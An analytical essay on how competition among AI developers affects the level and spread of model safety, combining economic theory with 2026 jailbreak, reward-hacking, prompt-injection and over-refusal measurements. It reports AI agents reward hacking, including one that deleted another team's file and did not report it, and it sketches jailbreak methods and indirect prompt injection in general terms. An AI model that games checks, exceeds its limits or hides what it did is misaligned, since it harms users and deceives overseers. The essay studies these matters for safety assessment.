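# Whether Market Competition Widens or Narrows Safety Differences Between AI Developers

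## What kind of product quality AI safety is

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop general-purpose AI models and sell access to them, usually by subscription or by usage. Their models differ in price, speed, ability and safety. Safety here means how often a model harms or misleads its users and how much it helps people who want to harm others. Outside testers have measured large gaps in safety between developers. Whether competition for customers narrows or widens these gaps is a question for industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how rival firms choose prices and quality. The answer depends a good deal on what kind of quality safety is.

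*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) summarises economists' standard account of why a profit-seeking firm would make its product safe. If customers know how safe each product is and prefer the safer one, they will avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, and the firm that sold it will also lose reputation. With AI, customers may not know how safe each product is, and they may not prefer the safer one.

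### What buyers can see

Clothes are the usual example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before buying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality only by drinking it. A car repair is a credence good, because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A driver who pays for a new engine knows that the car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have fixed it. All three examples come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good", adding it to Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification.

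Most products have more than one kind of quality. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey article, recommends applying the labels to a product's attributes instead of to the whole product, which is certainly necessary for an AI model.

Speed is a search attribute. Anyone with a free trial can judge it within a minute, about as easily as the price.

Accuracy on checkable tasks is an experience attribute. A programmer asks for a function, runs it, and sees whether it works. But Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, point out that generated code may fail only in rare cases that the user never thought to test. Learning by experience also requires that what a user learns from one purchase apply to the next. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study in which people choose among simulated AI systems of good and bad quality,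 assumes a market so large that learning about one system by using it hardly helps with the next choice.

Hallucination, the confident statement of something false, is a credence attribute when the user cannot check the answer. Someone who asks a legal question gets a fluent paragraph with citations, and may not discover that a citation was invented until after acting on it, if ever.

Jailbreak robustness, or how hard it is to make a model give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse, is even harder for a buyer to judge. Ordinary use reveals almost nothing about it, because ordinary users do not ask for such help. Testing a model with one crude request does not reveal much either, because a model that is easy to jailbreak and one that is hard to jailbreak may both refuse it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100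 experts, describes how attackers get round refusals by rephrasing a request or by splitting a harmful task into steps that look innocent. Someone skilled has to spend hours attacking a model to find out how well it resists such methods.

A mechanic knows whether an engine needed replacing, but an AI developer often doesn't know whether its model is safe, even though it knows more about the model than any customer does. Askell and colleagues note that neural networks are hard to interpret and that nobody can list every input they might receive. A developer can therefore sell an unsafe model in good faith, and one that overrates its own safeguards will spend too little on them.

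### Who gets hurt

Some safety protects the buyer, since a model that gives bad medical advice, leaks a client's files or deletes a customer's database hurts the person or company that paid for it. Other kinds of safety protect third parties, such as the patients in a hospital whose computers an attacker has shut down with a model's help, or the victims of a weapon that a model helped somebody build. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

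In many products, the same safety feature protects both the buyer and other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car, so a driver who pays for good brakes for his own safety also protects pedestrians. Jailbreak robustness mostly protects people other than the buyer. An accountant who uses a model to reconcile invoices doesn't benefit from the safeguard that stops a stranger from getting its help with a pathogen.

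The accountant is also at risk from the pathogen, but one subscription barely changes the odds of an attack, so even a frightened and well-informed buyer has little selfish reason to pay extra for robustness. A few buyers are themselves the attackers and would pay for less of it. The main exceptions are customers such as a retailer that puts a chatbot on its website. The retailer suffers some of the embarrassment when a visitor talks the chatbot into saying something vile, so it may care a great deal about robustness.

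Victims of AI harms cannot easily get compensation from the developer. Bengio and colleagues list this among AI's market failures, because private firms have less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is non-consensual intimate images, which harm people who may never have used the product.

Safeguards can also make a model less useful. A filter strict enough to catch most questions about making a pathogen will also block some from biology students. Users notice this refusal of harmless requests, called over-refusal, at once. Bengio and colleagues describe the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness as a challenge for policymakers, and add that filters use extra computing power, which somebody has to pay for. The trade-off is not inevitable, since a better filter can catch more attacks while blocking fewer students.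 Where it does occur, a buyer notices the safeguard's drawbacks but not its benefits, and may sensibly choose the less robust of two models at the same price.

Products are vertically differentiated when they differ in a quality that every buyer would prefer more of at the same price. Reliability is clearly such a quality, but jailbreak robustness may not be, so results from economic models that assume vertical differentiation may not apply to it.

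The same caution applies to the textbook credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. This is useful because the driver already wants an honest repair and lacks only the evidence. Taxi passengers in a strange city and patients facing surgery also badly want quality they cannot judge, and better information helps them get it.

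Jailbreak robustness more closely resembles goods such as dolphin-friendly tuna or low-emission electricity, which are studied in a separate literature that Dulleck and colleagues mention but set aside. Buyers of these goods know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it or any benefit from it, because the benefit goes to others, such as the dolphins. Some shoppers still pay extra for the label out of conscience, and some AI customers might too. But even a perfectly accurate label on an AI model would describe a quality that many buyers do not particularly want.

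This affects how far the existing theory of AI markets applies. Zhang and colleagues observe that the organisation that buys an AI system, the employee who uses it and the person harmed by its errors are often different parties. But their formal model leaves out harm to third parties and covers reliability that benefits the product's user. If the model predicts too little investment in reliability, the underinvestment in jailbreak robustness should be worse, other things being equal.

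Safety also depends on the people who run the companies. Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of analysis that firms seek only profit, but they say this is implausible because employees and founders care how their products affect the world. They regard the assumption as a worst case. It is useful here because it isolates the effect of competition.

### The level and the spread

The safety level is the average safety of the models on the market. The safety spread is the difference in safety between developers, which can be measured as a range (best minus worst), a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) or a ratio (best divided by worst).

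They can move in opposite directions or together. For example, we could compare three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, by how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a field such as biology.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Level (average) | Range | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
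| At the start | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Alder pulls ahead | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 10.8 | 6 |
| All improve, Cedar most in proportion | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| All sink to Cedar's starting point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When Alder pulls ahead, every developer improves and the level more than doubles, but the spread widens on all three measures. When all three developers fall to four hours, the spread disappears and everybody is worse protected. A narrowing gap therefore does not by itself mean that safety has improved. In the row where Cedar improves most in proportion, the range grows from 4 hours to 10 while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, so whether the developers have converged depends on the measure. People who disagree about convergence are sometimes just using different measures.

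The spread matters for misuse as well as for fairness between firms, because attackers can choose which model to use. If Cedar's model is capable enough for the job, an attacker who would need thirty hours with Alder's model can use Cedar's instead and need only five, so Alder's stronger protection doesn't stop them. For some kinds of misuse, the least protected model that is capable enough therefore matters more than the market average. For harms to buyers, the average is a better guide, preferably weighted by how many people use each model.

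### What "more competition" means

People who argue about competition and safety often have different changes in mind. Some mean more firms, as when another laboratory starts selling a frontier model. Others mean closer substitutes. App builders can switch from one developer's model to a rival's by changing a line of code, so a small difference in price or quality moves a lot of business. From here on, "intensity of competition" means how readily customers switch, so two firms can compete more intensely than ten firms whose customers are locked in. Still others mean easier entry, as when a newcomer can build on a model that somebody else has published for free. Easier entry matters even before anyone enters if incumbents fear that someone will.

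The distinction changes the predictions. Vives (2008) analyzes theoretically how competition affects investment in reducing production costs. It finds that adding firms tends to lower spending per firm, while making products closer substitutes raises it, provided average demand for each product does not shrink. Lower entry costs bring in more firms and products but reduce spending on each product. Vives extends these results to investment in product quality. Intuitively, an extra rival leaves each firm with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of an improvement, whereas the same improvement wins more customers when products are closer substitutes.

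Schmutzler (2010), in *The Relation Between Competition and Innovation*, is less confident of any general rule. In Schmutzler's framework, tougher competition discourages investment by cutting the profit on each sale, but encourages it by making sales respond more strongly to a firm's advantage over its rival, and either effect can be larger. Unlike Vives, who considers firms that start out equal, Schmutzler lets one start ahead and finds that competition is more likely to raise the leader's investment than the laggard's. For a laggard far enough behind, the effect is robustly negative. The same change in the market could therefore raise one firm's effort and lower another's, directly affecting the spread between them. Competition is also less likely to raise investment when rivals can easily copy the results, as they can with a published safety technique.

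Both economists study improvements that buyers respond to, such as a lower price or better quality, but buyers can't respond to safety they can't see. Profit on each sale falls whether or not customers can see the safeguards, while a developer gains extra customers only if they notice the safeguards and care about them.

### The possible outcomes

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each firm, in which no firm could earn more by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Economists therefore use it to predict where a market will settle.

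Zhang and colleagues apply the test to two developers, each of which decides whether to pay a fixed sum to build a more reliable model that also costs more to run. Low pooling, where neither firm invests in safety, is stable if a firm that invested alone would gain too little revenue to recover the outlay. High pooling, where both invest, is stable if a firm that stopped would lose more profit than it saved. In between, there may be a split outcome, where one developer sells a safer model, the other sells a cheaper one, and neither would gain by switching. For some costs, both low and high pooling are possible, so two markets with identical technology and customers could end up at opposite ends, depending on what each firm expected the other to do.

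Developers are equally safe under both low pooling and high pooling, but the level of safety is much higher under high pooling. Under a split, safety differs between developers, and the overall level is somewhere between the two. The question is which of these outcomes the market for AI models tends towards, and whether stronger competition, in each of its senses, moves the market from one outcome to another.

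## How far apart developers' safety records are

As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI score near the top of most independent AI safety tests, xAI, which makes the Grok models, scores near the bottom, and Google is usually in between. The gap between top and bottom is large on nearly every test, but its size depends a lot on what the test measures.

### The price of a jailbreak

To measure jailbreak robustness, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 how much an attacker would spend on queries to find a universal jailbreak for each of four developers' flagship models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than about $14,000.

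They began with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from publicly known jailbreaks. They made 1,000 random combinations of these, and an experienced attacker built another 500 by hand. They tried every combination on a few requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks, then tried the promising ones on many more. A combination counted as universal if it got usable help with at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of these fields.

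Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 combinations the expert put together, 385 (77%) were universal for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini. None of the 1,500 were universal for either of the other two models.

FAR.AI describes the gap as more than a hundredfold in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and dividing $14,000 by $58 gives about 240. But the $14,000 is a lower bound, so the true gap could be much larger. The bound also depends on the size of the test. If the team had tried twice as many attacks and failed every time, it would have been about twice as high.

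The $58 figure also depends on the method. It is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, counting close variants separately. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming just one, correcting for near-duplicates. That cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A less efficient attacker, who tests every candidate in full instead of dropping weak ones early, would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The gap between Grok and the lower bound for the leaders is then only about twentyfold. The models rank in the same order under every method.

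These ranges leave out biology, where none of the attacks behind the estimates was universal for any of the four models. The test therefore showed no difference between the developers in one of the fields that worries people most. This was a recent improvement for xAI, because ten of the expert's attacks had been universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse.

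The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but work better against well-defended models. Their automated judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. A clean result also doesn't mean that a model is secure. In covert tests in spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

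Safeguards also change after a test. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce over-refusal, while still blocking riskier subjects such as virology. The looser filter may stop attackers just as well, but FAR.AI's July result predates the change and can't show whether it does.

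Along with the prices, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of known types of attack that every frontier model should withstand. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that falls short is open to attacks that other developers already stop. According to FAR.AI, for every weakness it found, another developer already runs a defence in production against that class of attack. Developers that are behind therefore don't need a scientific breakthrough, but they may need time, since the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated work.

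### Grades for company practice

A company can be careless in ways that jailbreak tests would not reveal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and disclosure. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then gave each company letter grades, which the institute averaged on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

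Seven companies have appeared in every edition since Summer 2025. The lower rows of the table show the level and spread for those seven alone.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
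| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Level (average) | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Range | 2.27 | 1.65 | 2.19 |
| Ratio | 7.1 | 2.6 | 5.7 |

Between the two summers, the level rose a little. The standard deviation also rose, but the range and the ratio fell. The standard deviation rose only because of xAI, which lost nearly half its score while the other six companies all gained. Without xAI, the level rises from 1.43 to 1.60 and the standard deviation falls slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78.

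The Winter 2025 grades are a reason to put little weight on these changes in the grades. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in a few months and then fell by more than half, and it is hard to believe that the company's practices changed that much. The institute changed its indicators and its panel between editions, which probably explains much of the swing. A rise of 0.04 in the standard deviation over a year is negligible compared with swings of that size. The grades do support the conclusion that the spread was wide in 2025 and still wide in 2026.

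The ranking is more stable at the top than lower down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the first three places in all three editions. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, which is outside the group of seven, came last of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition. The three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, so home region does not explain the gap very well.

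The index mostly grades what companies do and publish, and only partly how their models behave. A company can score well by publishing a detailed safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and inviting outside auditors, and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak. No company, however highly ranked, got more than a C- for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The institute also faulted all of the top four for weakening their pledges to pause.

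### The newest models

OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all came out after FAR.AI's July test. All three have results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in early December 2026.

One benchmark measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

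Even at these seemingly low rates, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, getting chemical help would take an average of about 71 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 18 with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer.

The gap between OpenAI and Google is therefore about fourfold for chemical weapons and twofold for biological ones, much smaller than the gap FAR.AI found between them in July. Google may have caught up a good deal, but the tests also differ. FAR.AI searched for one attack that works on most requests, while Gray Swan counts every break. Nobody has published a price for Gemini 4 from FAR.AI's test.

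Gray Swan also tests for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats at its task, for instance by tampering with the checks on its work or overstepping a limit it should have respected. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

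Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. These estimates are rough because the test had only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is less certain than the gap between either of them and xAI.

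Reward hacking usually harms the customer who set the agent to work, or one of their colleagues. Developers ought therefore to have a stronger commercial reason to prevent it than to stop their models from helping strangers with weapons, yet the gap between the best and worst models is still very large. Perhaps customers often don't notice reward hacking, because when an agent fools the checks on its work, the job looks finished.

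The ranking is quite different on another of Gray Swan's benchmarks, which tests resistance to indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model will read while working for somebody else. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, while attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

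In November 2026, Gray Swan held a public competition in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to anonymised models. The same Nvidia model was the easiest to break. Attempts to break it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the most robust model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This is a reason for some caution, as with any rating agency that sells services to the companies it rates.

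### Refusing too little and too much

A developer can make a model look very safe by having it refuse everything. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, therefore scores models both on how many hazardous biology questions they refuse and on how many harmless or borderline ones they answer. Its benchmark has 542 questions written by experts with doctorates. SecureBio has run the benchmark regularly on models from ten developers since October 2026, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives the first results.

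Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions throughout. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% in early October and about 80% a month later, so the gap nearly doubled, from about 10 percentage points to about 19. Neither was a new model, and SecureBio traces the drop to the filters around Grok, which the developer can adjust at any time without telling customers.

Grok was far more helpful than Opus 5.5 with ordinary biology. It answered 97% to 99% of the harmless and borderline questions, while Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% in late October. A week later Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% and still refused nearly every hazardous question, so Anthropic evidently could reduce over-refusal with little loss of safety. But a biology student who tried both models in November would still have had good reason to prefer Grok.

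SecureBio had already seen a large change in the other direction when Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous questions rose from 46% to 74% after its release. Almost all of the new refusals came from a separate filter, not the model itself. Such a filter might also explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for a model that was weak in every other field, though the published dates do not establish that Google had the filter in place when FAR.AI ran its tests.

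If safety includes not refusing harmless requests, a ranking depends on how much weight over-refusal gets. With SecureBio's November figures, a simple average of the two scores puts Grok 4.7 ahead of Opus 5.5, at about 89 to 78. Opus 5.5 ranks higher only if refusing hazardous questions counts for more than about 68% of the total.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for buyers, launched its Safety Index in December 2026. The score, as described in the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. The index draws on five evaluations, one of which applies common jailbreak methods. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias.

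Customers can reach closed models only through the developer's own service, so Artificial Analysis tests them with the developer's filters in place. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters, because anyone who downloads a model can do the same. This is a fair picture of what an attacker faces. But a developer of open-weight models can score badly even if it trained its model as carefully as a rival did, because it cannot put a filter around a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

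### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models also differ a great deal from one another. In December 2026, Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, tested 15 open-weight models, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests about hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations and gave each model every request five times. The models acted as agents with tools in an environment cut off from the internet.

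The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. Among Chinese companies' models, it was 8.4% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

Repeated tries raised the success rate here too. If at least one success in five tries is enough, the average rises from 15% to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash reaches 68.3%. The ratio between the worst and the average model falls from about 2.9 to 2.4, so the spread depends partly on how many tries the tester allows.

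Arena has not yet tested any closed models this way, so its results don't show how these 15 compare with Claude or GPT. All 15 lack the protection of a hosted service, so the twelvefold gap between them must come largely from how their developers trained them.

### Whether the rankings agree

Three of the measures cover all four of the developers that FAR.AI tested.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
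|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 (Timm and colleagues) | none found below about $14,000 | none found below about $14,000 | $278 | $58 |
| Company practice out of 4, Summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |
| Reward hacking by recent models, December 2026 (Faisal) | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% to 19.5% | 50.9% |

All three rank xAI last and Google third, and they differ only on which of the other two comes first. This is more agreement than one might expect from tests of such different things, and it suggests that some developers are generally more careful than others. But four companies are a small sample, and the rankings partly rely on the same evidence, since the institute's panel also considers how models perform on safety benchmarks.

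The measures disagree much more about how far apart the developers are. Google is close behind OpenAI on company practice, with 2.01 against 2.28. On the cost of a jailbreak, however, Google is in the same class as xAI, and its models are at least fifty times cheaper to break than OpenAI's on FAR.AI's headline figures. Part of the order reverses on prompt injection and on over-refusal. A buyer who wants an agent to read untrusted web pages and a government worried about chemical weapons could therefore reasonably rank the same four companies differently.

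Some evidence suggests that safety improves with capability, in which case developers with weaker safety records could catch up as their models improve. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. Reward hacking rates have also fallen from one generation to the next at two of the companies, from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 19.5% or less for the Gemini 4 models.

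Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, an older flagship. It found none for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which their makers had already replaced by the time FAR.AI finished testing. At least for jailbreaks, a model's developer was a better guide to its vulnerability in July than its age was.

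## When buyers can see safety, competition pushes firms apart

In the standard economic model of a market where buyers can see safety as easily as price, the less safe developer chooses to stay behind, even when catching up would cost nothing.

### Why a rival would stay behind

Suppose two firms sell models that are equally safe and otherwise identical. Buyers take the cheaper one, so the firms keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer, and neither makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If one model is safer and some buyers care more about safety than others, both firms can make a profit, because those buyers pay extra for the safer model and the rest take the cheaper one.

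*Price competition, quality and income disparities* (Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) works out the prices in a market like this, with two firms whose products cost nothing to make and buyers who differ in income. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) lets firms choose their quality too. Each firm decides whether to enter, then picks a quality, and sets its price only after seeing its rivals' qualities. Price comes last because a firm can change it at will, while changing the product takes longer.

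In a simple version, a buyer with taste θ gets a benefit of θs − p from buying a product of quality s at price p, and zero from buying nothing. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and quality costs nothing to produce. The leading firm has chosen the highest possible quality, 1, and charges P. Its rival picks a lower quality s and charges p.

The buyer who is indifferent between the two products has a taste of (P − p)/(1 − s), and buyers with a stronger taste buy from the leader. The buyer who is indifferent between the rival's product and nothing has a taste of p/s. If each firm sets its best price given the other's, the leader charges 2(1 − s)/(4 − s) and the rival charges s(1 − s)/(4 − s). The rival's profit is s(1 − s)/(4 − s)², which is highest when s is 4/7. *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation* (Choi and Shin, 1992) derived this fraction and showed that the rival's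 price is then 2/7 of the leader's.

| Rival's quality | Leader's price | Rival's price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.213 | 0.013 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.250 | 0.071 | 0.146 | 0.021 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Above 4/7, the rival earns less by improving its product, because the leader responds to the closer competition by cutting its price. If the rival matches the leader's quality, it earns nothing. The leader has no reason to lower its quality either, since Shaked and Sutton prove that both firms earn more when the better product improves.

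A monopolist in this market would sell quality 1 at a price of 0.5, and half the buyers would take it. When a rival offers quality 4/7, prices are much lower and seven-eighths of buyers buy something. Competition widens the spread in quality and lowers the average quality of the products from 1 to 0.79, although the best product is no worse. Quality here is measured by what buyers will pay, so 4/7 is not a forecast of how two developers would compare in hours or dollars per jailbreak.

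### Similar buyers and extra firms

*Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation* (Wauthy, 1996) finds that the fraction 4/7 holds only if the keenest buyer values quality more than about 8.66 times as much as the least keen. When buyers are more alike, a price war is harder to avoid, and the rival may have to choose a quality further below the leader's. If the keenest buyer values quality four times as much as the least keen, the rival chooses 2/5 of the leader's quality, and at three times it chooses 1/4. Below two times, the leader takes the whole market. Broad agreement among buyers that safety matters could therefore widen the gap between two developers or, if buyers are similar enough, drive the less safe one out.

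A third firm changes the result. Shaked and Sutton study a market where the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. Only the two best products can sell, because competition makes them so cheap that nobody would take a worse one even for free. With three firms in the market, no firm wants to be the worst, so they all choose the highest quality and competition drives the price to zero. This is high pooling, but the firms earn nothing from it. If entering costs anything, a third firm that foresees this outcome stays out, and the two that enter choose different qualities.

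With more firms, safety would thus converge at a high level if something other than expected profit kept them in the market. The existence of more than two AI developers does not refute the theory, because a wider range of buyers' incomes leaves room for more firms, and developers also differ in ways other than quality.

Only two firms enter, however small the cost of entry, so even a very large market would stay concentrated. John Sutton later developed this idea into a general account of concentrated industries. When firms improve quality through fixed spending, such as research, a bigger market leads existing firms to spend more, and a newcomer has to spend more to keep up. The argument is weaker if better products also cost much more per unit to make, because the highest-quality firms then cannot cut their prices far enough to drive cheap products out of the market.

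AI safety has both fixed and per-use costs. A developer pays once to train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to have experts attack it, but a filter uses computing power on every query. In *A Note on the Costs of Quality in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, Michaelis and Ziesemer (2025) include both kinds of cost and find that the low-quality firm earns more when the unit cost of quality rises. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore gain if safeguards became more expensive for all developers to run.

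### When competition gets tougher

The comparisons so far have changed only the number of firms. Motta (1993), in *Endogenous Quality Choice*, comes closer to testing the intensity of competition by comparing two ways a pair of firms might compete. In price competition, each firm sets a price and serves whoever comes. In quantity competition, each commits to selling a certain amount, and prices adjust until it all sells. Quantity competition is less intense because a firm that has committed to an amount cannot take a rival's customers by undercutting. Motta finds that the firms choose qualities that are further apart under price competition.

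The table gives the results when tastes again run from 0 to 1 and each firm's fixed cost is half the square of its quality. The qualities under price competition follow from the solution in *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs* (Liao, 2008). Those under quantity competition come from *Quantity Restrictions and Endogenous Quality Choice* (Herguera, Kujal and Petrakis, 1994). *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) gives the same numbers. Both pairs of qualities satisfy the equations for each firm's best choice.

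| | Quantity competition | Price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Better product's quality | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Worse product's quality | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Level (simple average) | 0.171 | 0.151 |
| Level (weighted by sales) | 0.191 | 0.185 |
| Range | 0.162 | 0.205 |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Better firm's profit | 0.0195 | 0.0244 |
| Worse firm's profit | 0.0027 | 0.0015 |

Tougher competition hardly changes the quality of the better product but cuts the quality of the worse one nearly in half, so the gap between them widens. Average quality falls, though only by about 3% when weighted by sales, because most customers buy the better product. The better firm even earns more when competition is tougher, because the two products are then so far apart in quality.

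Price competition is still better for the economy by Motta's simple measure of welfare. Prices are lower, and about 79% of buyers are served instead of 73%. But the measure leaves out third parties, who could well be worse off if the cheaper model helps someone attack them.

If the number of buyers doubles, an improvement in quality earns twice as much, and in this model both firms double their quality. The gap between them therefore doubles too, while the ratio stays at 5.3.

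### Whose taste for safety counts

Even when everybody can see quality, a firm may offer the wrong amount of it. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traces the problem to information missing from prices. A firm that charges everyone the same price focuses mostly on its marginal buyer, the customer who would leave first if the deal got slightly worse. The price does not show how much its more committed customers value quality.

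Suppose a small improvement in safeguards would cost a developer $2 per client each month. The average client would pay $5 more for it, but the marginal client would pay only $1 more. If the developer raises its price by $1 to keep all its clients, it loses $1 per client, so it skips the improvement even though the average client values it at more than it costs. In the worked example with a rival at 4/7, the leader's marginal buyer has a taste for quality of 0.42, while its average buyer has a taste of 0.71.

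A developer may also spend more on safety than its average customer wants, if the customers most likely to leave are the ones who worry most about safety. Spence points out that to correct the error, a regulator would need to know how much the average customer values safety, which is hard to find out. For jailbreak robustness, even the average customer's valuation would be too low, because it leaves out the harm to victims of misuse.

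Firms have oversupplied quality that customers can see. Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019) estimate that quality in US cable television between 1997 and 2006 was 23% to 55% higher than was best for society, and prices 33% to 74% higher. They attribute the excess quality to competition from high-end satellite providers. A strong rival at the top of the market can therefore raise quality. The simple model does not include this effect because its leader already offers the maximum quality.

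### How well AI fits the model

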